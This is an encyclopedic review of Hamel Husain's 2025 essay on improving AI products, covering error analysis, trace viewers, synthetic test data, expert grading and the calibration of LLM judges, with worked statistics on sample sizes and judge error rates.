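# Hamel Husain's "A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products" (2025)

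## What the essay is and how it restates Husain's 2024 essay on evals

Hamel Husain's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025) is an essay about why some teams that build products on AI models improve them quickly while others stall. Husain, a machine-learning engineer and consultant, opens with a scene from his own work. The technical lead of an AI team is showing him the architecture, which has one part that fetches documents for the model to read and another that routes requests, and describing a new framework the team is trying out. When Husain asks how they measure whether any of this works, nobody has an answer.

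He reports having had this conversation dozens of times in two years, with teams that had spent weeks building and could not tell whether their changes were helping or hurting. He finds the mistake understandable. New tools come out every week, and which database or model supplier to use is at least a question that a team can settle. But the successful teams among the 30 or more companies he has advised hardly talk about tools, he writes. They put their effort into measuring the product and changing it again. Six recommendations follow:

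1. Read records of what the product actually did, note what went wrong and count each kind of failure (he calls this error analysis).
2. Build a small custom viewer that makes those records easy to read.
3. Let the people who know the subject, such as teachers or lawyers, write the model's instructions themselves.
4. If the product has no users yet, have a language model invent realistic requests to test it with.
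5. Keep checking automated graders against human judgement, so that people have reason to go on trusting the scores.
6. Plan the work as a series of experiments, without promising particular features by particular dates.

### The vocabulary

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from a vast amount of text and produces text in response to text. In Husain's essay the LLM is usually part of another product, such as an assistant that answers apartment hunters on behalf of a landlord. The company writes the model's instructions, known as the prompt, and connects the model to its own calendar and database. A failure in any of these parts can give a renter the wrong viewing time.

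Somebody has to read the trace to find out. *AI Evals* (2026), a long set of questions and answers that Husain keeps with the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, defines a trace as the complete record from a user's first query to the final response. The record includes the messages, the retrieved documents and the tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software.

Husain uses "eval" to mean a repeatable check of whether a particular product does what its makers want. People also use the word for benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that cancels customers' orders. Its evals might check that it picks the right order and waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer that the order is cancelled. The underlying model's score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions gives little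 information about whether the agent does either.

Plain code can run some evals, but others need judgement, and for those a team may use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs. Husain uses "alignment" to mean how well such a judge agrees with a human grader. The essay does not discuss the values of AI systems or catastrophic risk.

### Husain's background and the essay's publication

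Husain says he has worked as a machine-learning engineer for more than 20 years, including at Airbnb and GitHub. According to a 2019 O'Reilly conference biography, he worked on growth marketing at Airbnb and built automated machine-learning tools at DataRobot. He now consults as Parlance Labs and teaches a course on evals with Shankar. He therefore earns his living from the problem the essay describes, though much of his advice is to buy fewer tools.

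Some of the essay's ideas already appear in Husain's best-known research from his years at GitHub. In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) built a public test of code search, in which a system must match a plain-English request to the right function among about 6 million from open-source projects. Programmers rated about 4,000 results for 99 queries, using a simple web page that showed one result at a time with a box for notes. The page also linked to the original code, because some raters in early trials had wanted the context.

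The team also had a more convenient measure, how well a model could match a function to its own documentation. A self-attention model, the most powerful they tried, did best on that measure, but the simplest neural model beat it on real queries with human ratings. Husain and colleagues attributed this to the training data, because documentation is a poor match for what people type into a search box. Choosing a model by the convenient measure would have meant choosing the wrong one, which is close to the complaint Husain made about dashboards six years later.

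Husain published the essay on his blog on 24 March 2025 and emailed it to subscribers the same day. In the emailed *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025), he promised seven lessons, and Conffab's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025), a short notice two days later, quoted the same seven. The web text now has six because Husain has since folded an opening section about preferring tools to process into the section on error analysis.

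The essay lost a good example when it was shortened. A recruiting platform used AI to draft emails to job candidates and judged the drafts by how much recruiters edited them, on the theory that a good draft needs little editing. When Husain and the platform's team read actual examples, they found that many recruiters were not native speakers and were adding mistakes. Hiring managers consistently preferred the less-edited versions. This metric was tailor-made and still went wrong, which makes the example harder to dismiss than the generic "helpfulness" scores the current text mainly criticizes.

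O'Reilly, the technology publisher, ran the essay on its Radar site on 15 April 2025 under the original title. In June it published a 38-page report by Husain with much the same contents, *A Practical Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025). Gregor Ojstersek's newsletter *Engineering Leadership* then ran a two-part version, partly behind a paywall, with *Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products Part 1* (Ojstersek and Husain, 2025) appearing on 13 August and *Part 2* a week later. The August text has the shortened opening, so Husain had made that cut by then. Shankar and Husain's *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026) expands the ideas into a 240-page book.

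### The 2024 essay

Husain had made the core of the argument a year earlier in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024), published on 29 March 2024. He claimed that unsuccessful LLM products almost always share one root cause, the lack of a robust system for evaluating them. He wrote that a team has to quickly judge quality, debug problems and change the system's behaviour, but that many people work only on changing the behaviour and never get the product past a demo.

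Husain's example was Lucy, a chat assistant made by Rechat, whose software real-estate agents use to manage contracts, appointments and property searches. Lucy lets them ask for these things in ordinary language. At first, rewriting the prompt brought fast progress, but the gains stopped as Lucy took on more jobs. Fixing one failure led to others. The team had only general impressions of how well Lucy did across its tasks, and the prompt kept growing as they added special cases.

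Husain and Rechat got past this with evals at three levels, which rise in cost and which he therefore runs at different rates.

| Level | What happens | How often Husain runs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit tests | Code checks the output against a fixed rule | Often on every code change |
| 2. Human and model grading | People read traces and label them good or bad, and an LLM judge grades more of them | On a set schedule |
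| 3. A/B tests | Some users get the new version and others the old, and the team compares what they do | Only after significant product changes |

The listing finder shows how to unit-test a language model. An agent asks Lucy for homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for less than $2 million. The LLM turns that sentence into a database query, and the software runs the query and returns a list of properties. Husain's example test suite has three such requests: one that should match exactly one listing, one that should match more than one, and one that should match none. Each request has an assertion, a line of code that fails unless a condition holds. These assertions check that the list has the expected number of entries. Nobody has to read the results, so the team can run the test all the time.

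Husain calls the example oversimplified, and a query that returns one house, but the wrong one, would indeed pass the first test. Another of Rechat's tests is stricter. A language model writes pairs of instructions, the first to create a contact and the second to look up that contact. The test runs both and checks that the lookup returns exactly one result. A third kind of test applies to every feature and searches Lucy's replies for internal database identifiers, which users should never see.

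Rechat has hundreds of these tests. Husain says that, unlike ordinary software, an AI product does not have to pass all of them, and that how many failures to tolerate is a product decision.

At the second level, Rechat logged its traces, and Husain's team built a viewer that showed the trace, the feature under test and links to the customer database on one screen. He reserved A/B tests for mature products. He also discussed fine-tuning at length, which is training a model further on selected examples. Fine-tuning fixed failures in Lucy that no prompt could. He argued that almost all the work of fine-tuning is assembling good examples, and that a team with working evals already has the tools to do this.

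### What changed between the two essays

Much of the 2025 essay restates the 2024 one. In both, Husain wants to remove all friction from reading data and recommends a custom viewer. His estimate of the time needed to build one fell from less than a day in 2024 to hours in 2025, with AI coding tools. He also became more critical of generic metrics. In 2024 he briefly advised against relying on them, but in 2025 he called them "worse than useless" because a team may mistake an improving score for progress while users still can't do basic tasks.

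He prefers a good-or-bad label in both essays too. In 2024 his reason was that finer ratings are more of a burden to manage. In 2025 he added that graders struggle to tell a 3 from a 4. His earlier project, CodeSearchNet, offers some support for this. Its raters used a four-point scale, and where two or more of them had rated the same result, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). However, Husain and his colleagues blamed the open-endedness of the task, and the raters might not have agreed any more on a yes-or-no question about relevance.

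The 2025 essay also reuses the Rechat listing test, with its cases for one, many or no matches, and adds a fourth case for invalid search terms. Husain now combines these cases with a list of features and a list of customer types, so that a language model can write test requests for each combination.

The largest change is where a team should begin. In 2024 Husain advised getting through a good portion of the unit tests before moving on to model-based ones, and he suggested studying traces to anyone who had trouble thinking of assertions. In 2025 he advises reading traces first and writing tests for the failures they reveal, such as the date-handling errors one founder's team found in its apartment-leasing assistant. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because Rechat was already adding tests whenever users turned up new failures. It still matters for a team starting out, because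 tests written before reading any traces cover only the failures someone anticipated. The ways a conversation with a prospective tenant might go wrong are much harder to list in advance than the ways a property search might end.

The 2025 essay also has a wider audience. The 2024 essay is mostly a manual for the engineer who will write the tests, while the new material concerns subject experts who should be writing prompts, graders whose standards shift as they grade (researchers call this criteria drift), and executives who want a roadmap. The evidence is also broader, covering half a dozen companies more briefly than the 2024 essay covers its one product.

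To make room, Husain dropped the 2024 essay's three levels. A/B testing appears only in a remark he quotes from another engineer, and fine-tuning is barely mentioned. I think the loss of the levels matters, but only for practical reasons. The later essay has no equivalent schedule, so a team that wants to know what to run on every code change still needs the 2024 essay.

Husain now presents the two essays as parts 1 and 3 of a series. Part 2 is *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024), a guide to building an LLM judge from one expert's pass-or-fail decisions and written critiques. Husain first published it in October 2024 under a different title. In *30th October 2024*, the programmer Willison (2024) called it a sequel to the first essay.

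The series covers unit tests first, which is slightly at odds with Husain's present advice. Asked whether teams should write evaluators before they build features, Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no", because nobody can anticipate what will break. They make an exception for rules that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor, and Rechat's ban on showing database identifiers would qualify. In September 2026, Husain tried software from the AI company Anthropic that listed possible failures and prompted him to pick one to turn into an eval. His first objection was that he had not yet read any of the conversations (Husain, 2026, *Claude's new auto eval tool*).

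## Error analysis and the custom data viewer

Husain's objection to writing tests before reading anything belongs to a wider argument against what he calls the "tools first" mindset. The argument has three premises:

1. Generic metrics, such as off-the-shelf scores for helpfulness or hallucination, do not track the problems that a product's users actually have.
2. A dashboard full of metrics splits a team's attention.
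3. Only reading traces shows which failures matter for this product.

He concludes that a team should read its traces before it chooses a tool or a metric.

Husain supports the first premise only with an anecdote about teams that celebrated a 10% better helpfulness score that meant little to their users. The anecdote is plausible. An assistant can be polite and write good English while booking a viewing for the wrong Saturday, and a grader that checks only for helpfulness may well approve.

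A ready-made metric may still work, and a team can check by labelling some of its own traces and comparing the labels with the scores. LangChain, which sells an eval platform called LangSmith, now offers an evaluator that customers can switch on without writing a prompt or choosing a model. Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy (2026), in *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error*, report frontier-level accuracy at a fraction of the cost. A leasing company would still need to know whether the evaluator detects wrong dates. In their FAQ, Husain and Shankar reject generic metrics as measures of quality but accept them as a way to find traces worth reading.

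Custom metrics could also split a team's attention, since Husain and Shankar expect a team to end up with many evals of its own. Error analysis gives the team an order of priority.

The "only" in the last premise is too strong, because complaints and cancelled subscriptions also reveal some failures. They don't reveal all of them, since a renter who gets the wrong date may simply rent elsewhere. Husain thinks teams neglect this work, and *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise complains that error analysis gets too little credit next to the latest tools.

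### How error analysis works

Husain's main example is Nurture Boss, whose AI assistant handles enquiries for apartment buildings. The work began in a spreadsheet with one conversation per row:

1. A person reads each conversation and writes a free-form note on anything that went wrong.
2. A language model sorts the notes into a list of common kinds of failure, known as a failure taxonomy.
3. The team labels each row with the kinds of failure it contains.
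4. The team counts the labels, for which a pivot table is enough.

Suppose a renter asks on 3 March to see a flat "two weeks from now" and the assistant books 10 March. Someone reading the conversation might note "booked one week ahead, not two". The model groups that note with others about dates, which adds one to the count of date problems.

Husain and Shankar have since described the process in more detail. They want the reader to record whatever makes the product less useful, even when the model didn't cause the problem. For example, the reader should note when a support assistant says an order has shipped but has no way to fetch the tracking link. The team can wait to look for causes until it has decided what to fix. Husain and Shankar also want a person to check the model's groups, because a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together under "login issues",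 although they need different fixes. The reader stops when new traces no longer show new kinds of failure.

For long conversations, Husain suggests noting only the first failure, since it often causes later ones. This saves time but can distort the count of failures. Handoffs to human staff tend to come late in a conversation, so a bad handoff that follows an earlier mistake may go unrecorded.

Husain calls this approach bottom-up. A top-down analysis starts from a list of likely problems, such as hallucination and toxicity, adds a few specific to the task, and looks for those. This is convenient and gives a team something to measure on the first day, but the list may omit the product's actual problems. Atla, a company that sells evaluation software, adds in *What works (and what doesn't) when automating error analysis* (2025) that a fixed list becomes outdated when the product or its subject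 changes.

When a product works in several steps, engineers can also count failures by step. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2* describes a research agent that writes search queries, runs them, picks sources and then writes a report. When a report is poor, a reviewer reads the output of each step to find the one that was materially worse than what a person would have produced. Husain and Shankar count failures in a table, with the last step that worked in the rows and the first that failed in the columns. In their example, from an agent that answers questions by querying a database, 12 failures fall between writing a query and running it, and only 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar task. Engineers can use these counts to decide where to look, but the counts don't measure how much the failures bothered users.

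### What Nurture Boss found

Husain reports that three kinds of failure made up over 60% of the problems at Nurture Boss: conversation flow (missing context and awkward responses), failures to hand over to a human, and rescheduling. When users gave a relative date, such as "two weeks from now", the assistant got it wrong in 66% of cases. The team sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for them and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%.

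The 66% is a share of date requests, while the 60% is a share of all recorded problems. A feature that fails two-thirds of the time can still cause few of a product's problems if hardly anyone uses it.

Husain says that the team annotated "dozens" of conversations, but he doesn't give the number of date requests behind either success rate or say how long it took to get from one to the other. Without the number of requests, readers can't tell how precise the rates are. If the 95% rate came from 38 successes in 40 requests, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%, so the assistant might still be failing one request in six, or almost none. With 380 successes in 400 requests, the interval would narrow to about 92% to 97%. In the slides for *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026), Husain himself lists scores without confidence intervals among the common pitfalls of evals.

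The improvement would hold even with the small sample. A starting score of 13 out of 40 has an interval of about 20% to 48%, well below 83%. The choice of test requests is a more serious concern. The team wrote tests for the failures it had found and then tracked its scores on them, so the 95% may describe the same phrasings it had been working on. Husain and Shankar warn of the same problem with LLM judges and advise setting some examples aside for a final check.

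There is also no comparison group, so nobody can tell how far the team would have got by other means, such as switching to a better model. When programmers discussed the FAQ online in July 2025, one engineer argued that moving to a newer model can fix a great deal at once. Husain and Shankar's answer is to ask whether error analysis suggests that the model is the problem. Date errors may or may not come from the model. A newer model still can't work out "two weeks from now" if the prompt never gives today's date. But if the model has the date and miscalculates, a newer one may well get it right, and a team with date tests can find out in an afternoon.

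Counting also has a limit that no sample size removes. Suppose a reader finds 50 faults in a leasing assistant:

| Kind of failure | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 14 | 28% |
| Handoffs to staff | 10 | 20% |
| Rescheduling | 8 | 16% |
| Everything else | 18 | 36% |

The top three kinds account for 32 faults, or 64%, much as at Nurture Boss. But in one of the other 18, the assistant might tell a blind renter that the building won't accept her guide dog. A ranking by frequency would put that fault last, even though it is worse than 14 awkward replies and could put the landlord in breach of housing law in the United States.

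The ranking also depends on how broad the categories are. If conversation flow were split into missing context and awkward responses, with seven faults each, both would rank below rescheduling.

The essay counts failures but doesn't rate their severity. In September 2026 Husain and Shankar suggested grouping checks by severity, with one pass rate for failures that should block a release and another for those the team can tolerate. A team starting out would benefit from adding a severity column to the spreadsheet.

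### The data viewer

A spreadsheet is better than nothing, in Husain's view, but he calls a custom viewer the most important investment an AI team can make. He had built one for Lucy, Rechat's assistant, by the time of the 2024 essay. In 2025 Husain gives five rules for a good one:

1. Show all the context in one place. For a leasing conversation that means the full chat and the scheduling information.
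2. Make feedback trivial to record, with one-click buttons for correct and incorrect in place of a long form.
3. Leave room for open-ended notes, because some problems won't fit the existing categories.
4. Make it quick to filter and sort. Nurture Boss can pick out voice calls, texts or web chats, or a single property.
5. Provide keyboard shortcuts, so that a reviewer can move through examples and label them without clicking.

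All five reduce friction. Husain has watched reviewers open several systems to understand one interaction and copy their descriptions of errors into a separate sheet. This slows the work, and he thinks it also discourages people from doing it at all. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to read a conversation and two more to find the calendar entry behind it. A hundred conversations then take five hours. With the calendar on the same screen, they take an hour and 40 minutes, which someone might fit into an afternoon.

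Husain claims that teams with thoughtfully designed viewers "iterate 10x faster" than teams without them. The essay includes no measurement to support this. The FAQ repeats the figure as something he often finds, also without data.

Husain's own numbers make the tenfold speedup hard to believe literally. Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time in their projects. If those projects had viewers, and the rest of the work, such as fixing bugs, takes equally long either way, then reading and evaluation would have to take 12 to 16 times as long without a viewer to make the whole cycle ten times as long. Hunting through other systems can triple the time per trace, as in the example above, but a twelvefold increase seems unlikely.

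A gap that large is more plausible if the teams without viewers hardly read their traces. In that case, part of the gap probably comes from other differences between teams that build viewers and teams that don't. But Husain's advice doesn't depend on the figure. If a viewer takes a few hours to build, saving three hours on every hundred traces soon makes up for that time.

### Building or buying

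The estimate of a few hours is disputed. In the same online discussion in July 2025, a maintainer of an open-source eval platform argued that anything beyond a rough first version is a full-time engineering project, and that teams should start from an existing platform. The maintainer has a stake in that advice, but another participant who declared none was no more eager to build an eval system than to write an analytics library.

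The maintainer and Husain are partly talking about different things. The maintainer meant a system that records traces, stores annotations and runs evals, while Husain means a screen for reading the data. Husain and Shankar agree that existing products handle the basics well, including logging and queues of traces for annotation, and Husain often builds his own tools on top of them. He complains that getting data out of these products can be hard, and he has had to write his own code to export traces in bulk.

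Husain (2025) also compared LangSmith, Braintrust and Arize Phoenix in *Selecting The Right AI Evals Tool* and found that none was best in every respect. The choice depends on factors such as a team's skills and existing technology. He had been reluctant to compare tools because people expect a tool to solve the problem for them, and because any comparison soon goes out of date.

According to the newsletter Product Growth, all three vendors let a reviewer attach notes to a trace, so a team that already pays for one can start reading traces there and build its own viewer once it knows what the vendor's tool lacks. Nurture Boss took roughly this route, starting with a spreadsheet and building a viewer later. Husain and Shankar acknowledge that a bought tool may be better for a company with dozens of annotators in different places and strict rules about who can see what.

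### Whether a model can do the reading

Even with a good viewer, somebody has to spend hours reading traces. The essay has a language model group the notes, but in 2025 Husain and Shankar said a model could not do the reading itself. In the podcast episode *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar describes pasting a trace into ChatGPT and asking whether the assistant was correct. ChatGPT says yes and misses the problems. In an FAQ answer first published in July 2025, Husain and Shankar advise readers never to skip the first reading or delegate it.

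By the summer of 2026, AI had a larger role in their error analysis. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes a tool Shankar demonstrated, in which a person annotates traces in a viewer while an AI agent updates the list of failures, checks earlier traces for each new kind of failure, and chooses what the person should read next.

The current FAQ gives a rule of thumb for this. An agent helps pick about 100 varied traces, and a person annotates at least 30 of them without its help. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar keep the first 30 free of suggestions because an agent's early guesses can bias the person, who may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would see.

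Husain and Shankar don't derive the number 30, but its effect can be calculated. In a random sample of 30 conversations, a failure that affects 5% of conversations has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects 1% has only a 26% chance. With 100 conversations, the chances rise to 99% and 63%. So the agent's help matters most for uncommon failures, which are also the ones the person is least likely to have described to it. They therefore advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

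Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a feature that does "first-pass error analysis" and lets engineers choose which of its findings to use. The feature starts from existing evals and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it is likely to be weakest on problems that no eval covers and no user reports.

Husain has tested automation of this kind twice. In July 2026 his consultancy published *Do Automated Evals Work?*, which compared automated eval systems with human annotations of 100 traces. He later wrote that a newer tool had found issues that such approaches missed.

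The newer tool was Anthropic's eval plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code. Husain and the engineer Isaac Flath tried it on a livestream in September 2026, using conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin found problems with handoffs to humans, formatting and voice calls. Husain called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in a single pass.

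He was much less happy with the next steps. Claude recommended an eval for the rules on transferring calls, and Husain and Flath accepted, as they thought a typical user would. Claude then put the conversations into text files and asked them to report any wrong labels in a separate chat. They told it to build a proper viewer instead. Later it showed them only the totals for each label and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they could not know without seeing the cases. The finished eval combined four checks into one pass-or-fail result, although only one needed an LLM judge and plain code could have handled the others.

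Husain decided not to use the plugin for now. His review covers one product and doesn't count what the plugin missed, and he and Shankar offer eval tools of their own. Still, the plugin did much better than ChatGPT did in Shankar's example. It found problems before either man had read the conversations, and most of Husain's complaints are about how it prompted them for their judgement. Those should be easier to fix than an inability to spot failures, and the plugin's author has told Husain that he will update it.

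## Domain experts, synthetic test data and graders that can be trusted

Husain, an engineer, could spot many of the leasing assistant's mistakes himself. But he thinks that for most products, one person who knows the subject should have the final word on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental-health assistant. He also wants that person to write the prompts.

### Experts as prompt writers

Husain describes an education startup whose product manager was an expert in learning design. She put teaching principles and sample dialogues into PowerPoint decks and presented them to the engineers, who turned them into prompts. He argues that "prompts are just English", so she could have written them herself.

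This would save time. It would also help the designer work out what she wants, since writing a prompt forces people to do that, as Husain and Shankar point out in *AI Evals*. Suppose she tells an AI tutor to give a hint before the answer, and it gives a stuck pupil the same hint three times. She will see at once that her instruction was incomplete, while an engineer might not notice the problem.

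Vendors such as LangSmith and Braintrust sell prompt playgrounds, where people can edit a prompt and compare the results. Husain considers these a good start but says that most AI applications "aren't just prompts". They also retrieve documents, call tools and apply business rules, and a playground can't easily run these steps. He therefore recommends an "integrated prompt environment", the product's own interface with an editable prompt added for staff. In his real-estate example, the team sees the same screen as the estate agents and can change the prompt there.

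This lets an expert see what the whole product does with a new prompt, but she can still change only the prompt, and often the better fix is elsewhere. Honeycomb sells software for monitoring other software, and its Query Assistant turns plain-English questions into database queries. In o11ycast's *Ep. #79, AI and Otel*, a podcast episode with Husain, Honeycomb's product manager Phillip Carter describes a common failure in which the model generated a query that counted distinct values in two columns when only one was allowed. His team wrote code that picked the first non-text column. A few fixes of this kind removed "a tremendous amount of the errors", and the team used the prompt for errors that code couldn't fix.

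An expert who could edit only the prompt would probably have added more instructions. She might also break something, since a prompt often specifies a format that other code has to read. The fact that prompts are "just English" is a good reason to let experts write the parts that carry their knowledge, but they still need an engineer's help. Husain's own practice allows for this, since he prefers to keep prompts in Git, which programmers use to track and review changes to code. He says that lawyers and accountants at GitHub used Git effectively through its friendlier interfaces.

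He also blames jargon for keeping experts out. Engineers at an education startup kept saying they would "build an agent" when the job was to write a prompt, and the learning specialists felt they had nothing to contribute. Husain would replace "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation) with "making sure the model has the right context to answer questions". He tells o11ycast that he doesn't let clients say "agents" in meetings.

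### Test requests for a product without users

An expert can't review conversations that haven't happened yet. For a new product, Husain suggests having a language model write the users' requests. Simply asking for test queries tends to produce generic, repetitive ones, so he first lists the ways in which requests can vary. For Rechat's assistant, Lucy, he used three lists:

| Features | Scenarios | Personas |
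|---|---|---|
| Property search | One exact match | First-time buyer |
| Market analysis | Several matches | Investor |
| Scheduling | No matches | Luxury client |
| Follow-up after a viewing | Invalid search criteria | Relocating family |

Taking one item from each list gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The model turns each into a request, such as a first-time buyer's search for a three-bedroom home under $500,000, ideally near parks. Some combinations make little sense, such as a follow-up after a viewing with invalid search criteria. Husain and Shankar suggest writing 20 combinations by hand to understand the problem, then having a model generate more and filter out the implausible ones.

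The requests also have to fit the data and rules of the system being tested. Rechat kept a database of listings known to trigger particular situations, and Husain recommends using real addresses, agents' actual calendars and rules such as notice periods for viewings. He also wants the team to verify that each request triggers the intended scenario. For example, a request meant to find no homes should return none.

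His sample code, which he calls very illustrative, doesn't quite do this. It checks that no listings fit the customer's price range and preferred areas, then asks the model to write the request. The model could still write a request with a higher price limit, which might match ten homes. Running the request through Lucy wouldn't reliably show whether any homes match, because Lucy might return nothing by misreading it. A safer method is to choose the search terms first, run them directly against the database, and have the model put them into words only if the result is empty.

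Husain has the model write inputs but not the expected answers, because those answers would carry the model's biases and limitations. Suppose a model miscalculates two weeks from 3 March as 10 March. If it supplies the expected answer and also runs the leasing assistant, the assistant will make the same mistake and pass the test. A calendar or database can supply the right answer in such cases, and a person can judge the rest.

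Husain says dozens of companies have proved the approach in production, though he gives no figures. *AI Evals* is more cautious. Synthetic data can't show how common a failure is among real users, but error analysis ranks failures by frequency. If a team generates one request per combination, scheduling gets a quarter of the requests, even if it makes up only 5% of real use.

Husain and Shankar also warn that synthetic requests are less reliable for specialised material such as legal filings and medical records, for languages with little training data, for user groups that models tend to misrepresent, and wherever nobody can check whether the examples are realistic. These limits affect some of the essay's own examples, because lawyers and doctors are among the experts it says jargon excludes. A law firm can use synthetic requests to find obvious faults, but it needs real documents before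 relying on the results.

### Why graders change their standards

Once there are conversations to grade, the expert needs to know what counts as good. Husain advises against treating a rubric written before grading as final because of criteria drift, the change in people's standards as they grade more outputs. The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Husain's co-teacher.

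They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. The user marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners who had built LLM products each tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The supplied task was to grade a model that had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them.

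Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift, each in five of the nine participants. People added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of them twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

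Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before grading outputs. That claim is too general to establish from nine people working briefly on tweets. A leasing manager with ten years' experience would probably start with firmer standards than an engineer who is new to the task. Shankar and colleagues reply that more time might not settle the criteria, because people were adapting them to what the model produced.

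The study better supports the weaker claim that a rubric written in advance will probably need revision. It doesn't show that such a rubric is useless. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and seven had asked for suggestions before grading anything. One of those seven later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

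Following the drift also carries a risk. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have found a more sensible standard, or they may have grown used to a fault. Husain recommends treating criteria as living documents, and a team that does so should record why each rule changed and regrade the examples it affects. Some rules shouldn't change at all. For example, a leasing assistant that refuses a renter's guide dog should fail no matter how often the grader has seen that mistake.

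### Pass-or-fail grades with written critiques

Husain wants the expert to pass or fail each output and explain the decision in writing. He argues that a 3 is hard to tell from a 4 on a five-point scale, and that a business using such a scale ends up choosing a cut-off for "good enough" anyway. Husain and Shankar add that graders often choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision.

The critique preserves the nuance. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant gives an investor the right market analysis but adds too much about the neighbourhood's demographics. The response passes, and the critique notes the unnecessary detail. The critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, because it may later go into an LLM judge's prompt as an example.

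A binary grade loses information. Two versions of a product might each pass 70% of the time, though one fails because of clumsy wording and the other because of wrong prices. If quality follows a bell curve and graders can score it exactly, replacing the scores with a pass or fail at the midpoint discards about 36% of the information about average quality. A team would then need about 57% more examples to detect the same small improvement. Husain and Shankar say the opposite, that 1–5 ratings need larger samples. That would be true only if people were considerably more consistent with pass-or-fail grades than with ratings.

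Experts can still disagree about where to draw the line between pass and fail. In the sample grades from *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an assistant that cancels a flight without asking for confirmation passes, even though the critique calls this a "critical oversight". An assistant that tells a locked-out user to click "Forgot Password" fails, partly for a lack of empathy. Another expert could reasonably reverse both grades.

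Husain and Shankar's best answer is to split a broad judgement into several narrow ones. If a response should contain five facts, a team can check for each and report that four were present. This restores a scale, and everyone knows which fact the missing point stands for. It works less well for qualities such as tone that don't divide into parts, where the team has to rely more on the critiques.

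### The Honeycomb judge

Experts can't grade everything, so Husain uses their grades to build an LLM judge. At Honeycomb, the expert was Carter. The judge had to decide whether Query Assistant had written a good query, since a query could run and still fail to answer the question.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* reproduces the judge's prompt, which describes Honeycomb's query language, gives guidelines and includes three graded examples with critiques. In one example, a user asks for the slowest trace, but the query returns only the longest duration over time, without identifying the trace. The judge must write its critique before giving a verdict.

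Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of requests, queries and the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own critiques and verdicts, and Husain revised the judge's prompt by hand to address the differences. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time.

Some of that agreement may have come from Carter's grades shifting towards the judge's. He could see its reasoning as he graded, and he said it made him realise he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. That may well have improved his grading, but it makes the 90% a less useful measure of how often the judge would agree with an expert who hadn't seen its answers. A team can avoid this problem by hiding the judge's verdicts until the expert has finished grading.

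Husain also says that including critiques in a judge's prompt often raises its agreement with people by 15–20%. He offers no data, and it is unclear whether he means a relative gain or percentage points. If agreement started at 75%, a 15% relative gain would raise it to about 86%, while a gain of 15 percentage points would raise it to 90%. A team with labelled examples can measure its own gain by running the judge with and without the critiques.

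### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose an expert marks 5 of 100 outputs as bad, and a judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with the expert 95% of the time but catches none of the failures.

This was less of a problem at Honeycomb because about half the test queries were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have scored only about 50%. Husain explains this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, but the 2025 essay repeats the 90% figure without the explanation. A reader whose product rarely fails could easily copy the wrong measure.

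*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes tests in which models judged feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. Most of the models approved the feedback almost regardless of whether it was correct.

Two separate rates expose this kind of judge:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
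- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails.

The judge that passes everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing judges by the average of the two rates. This judge's average is 50%, no better than a coin toss. They warn that precision, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct, also depends on how common failures are. Husain recommended precision and recall in 2024, but he and Shankar now recommend TPR and TNR.

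### Correcting the pass rate

Even a fairly good judge gives a biased pass rate. Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, and give it 100 outputs of which 60 are good:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Bad outputs | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All outputs | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The judge reports a pass rate of 66% when the true rate is 60%. A team that knows the two error rates can work backwards:

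true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

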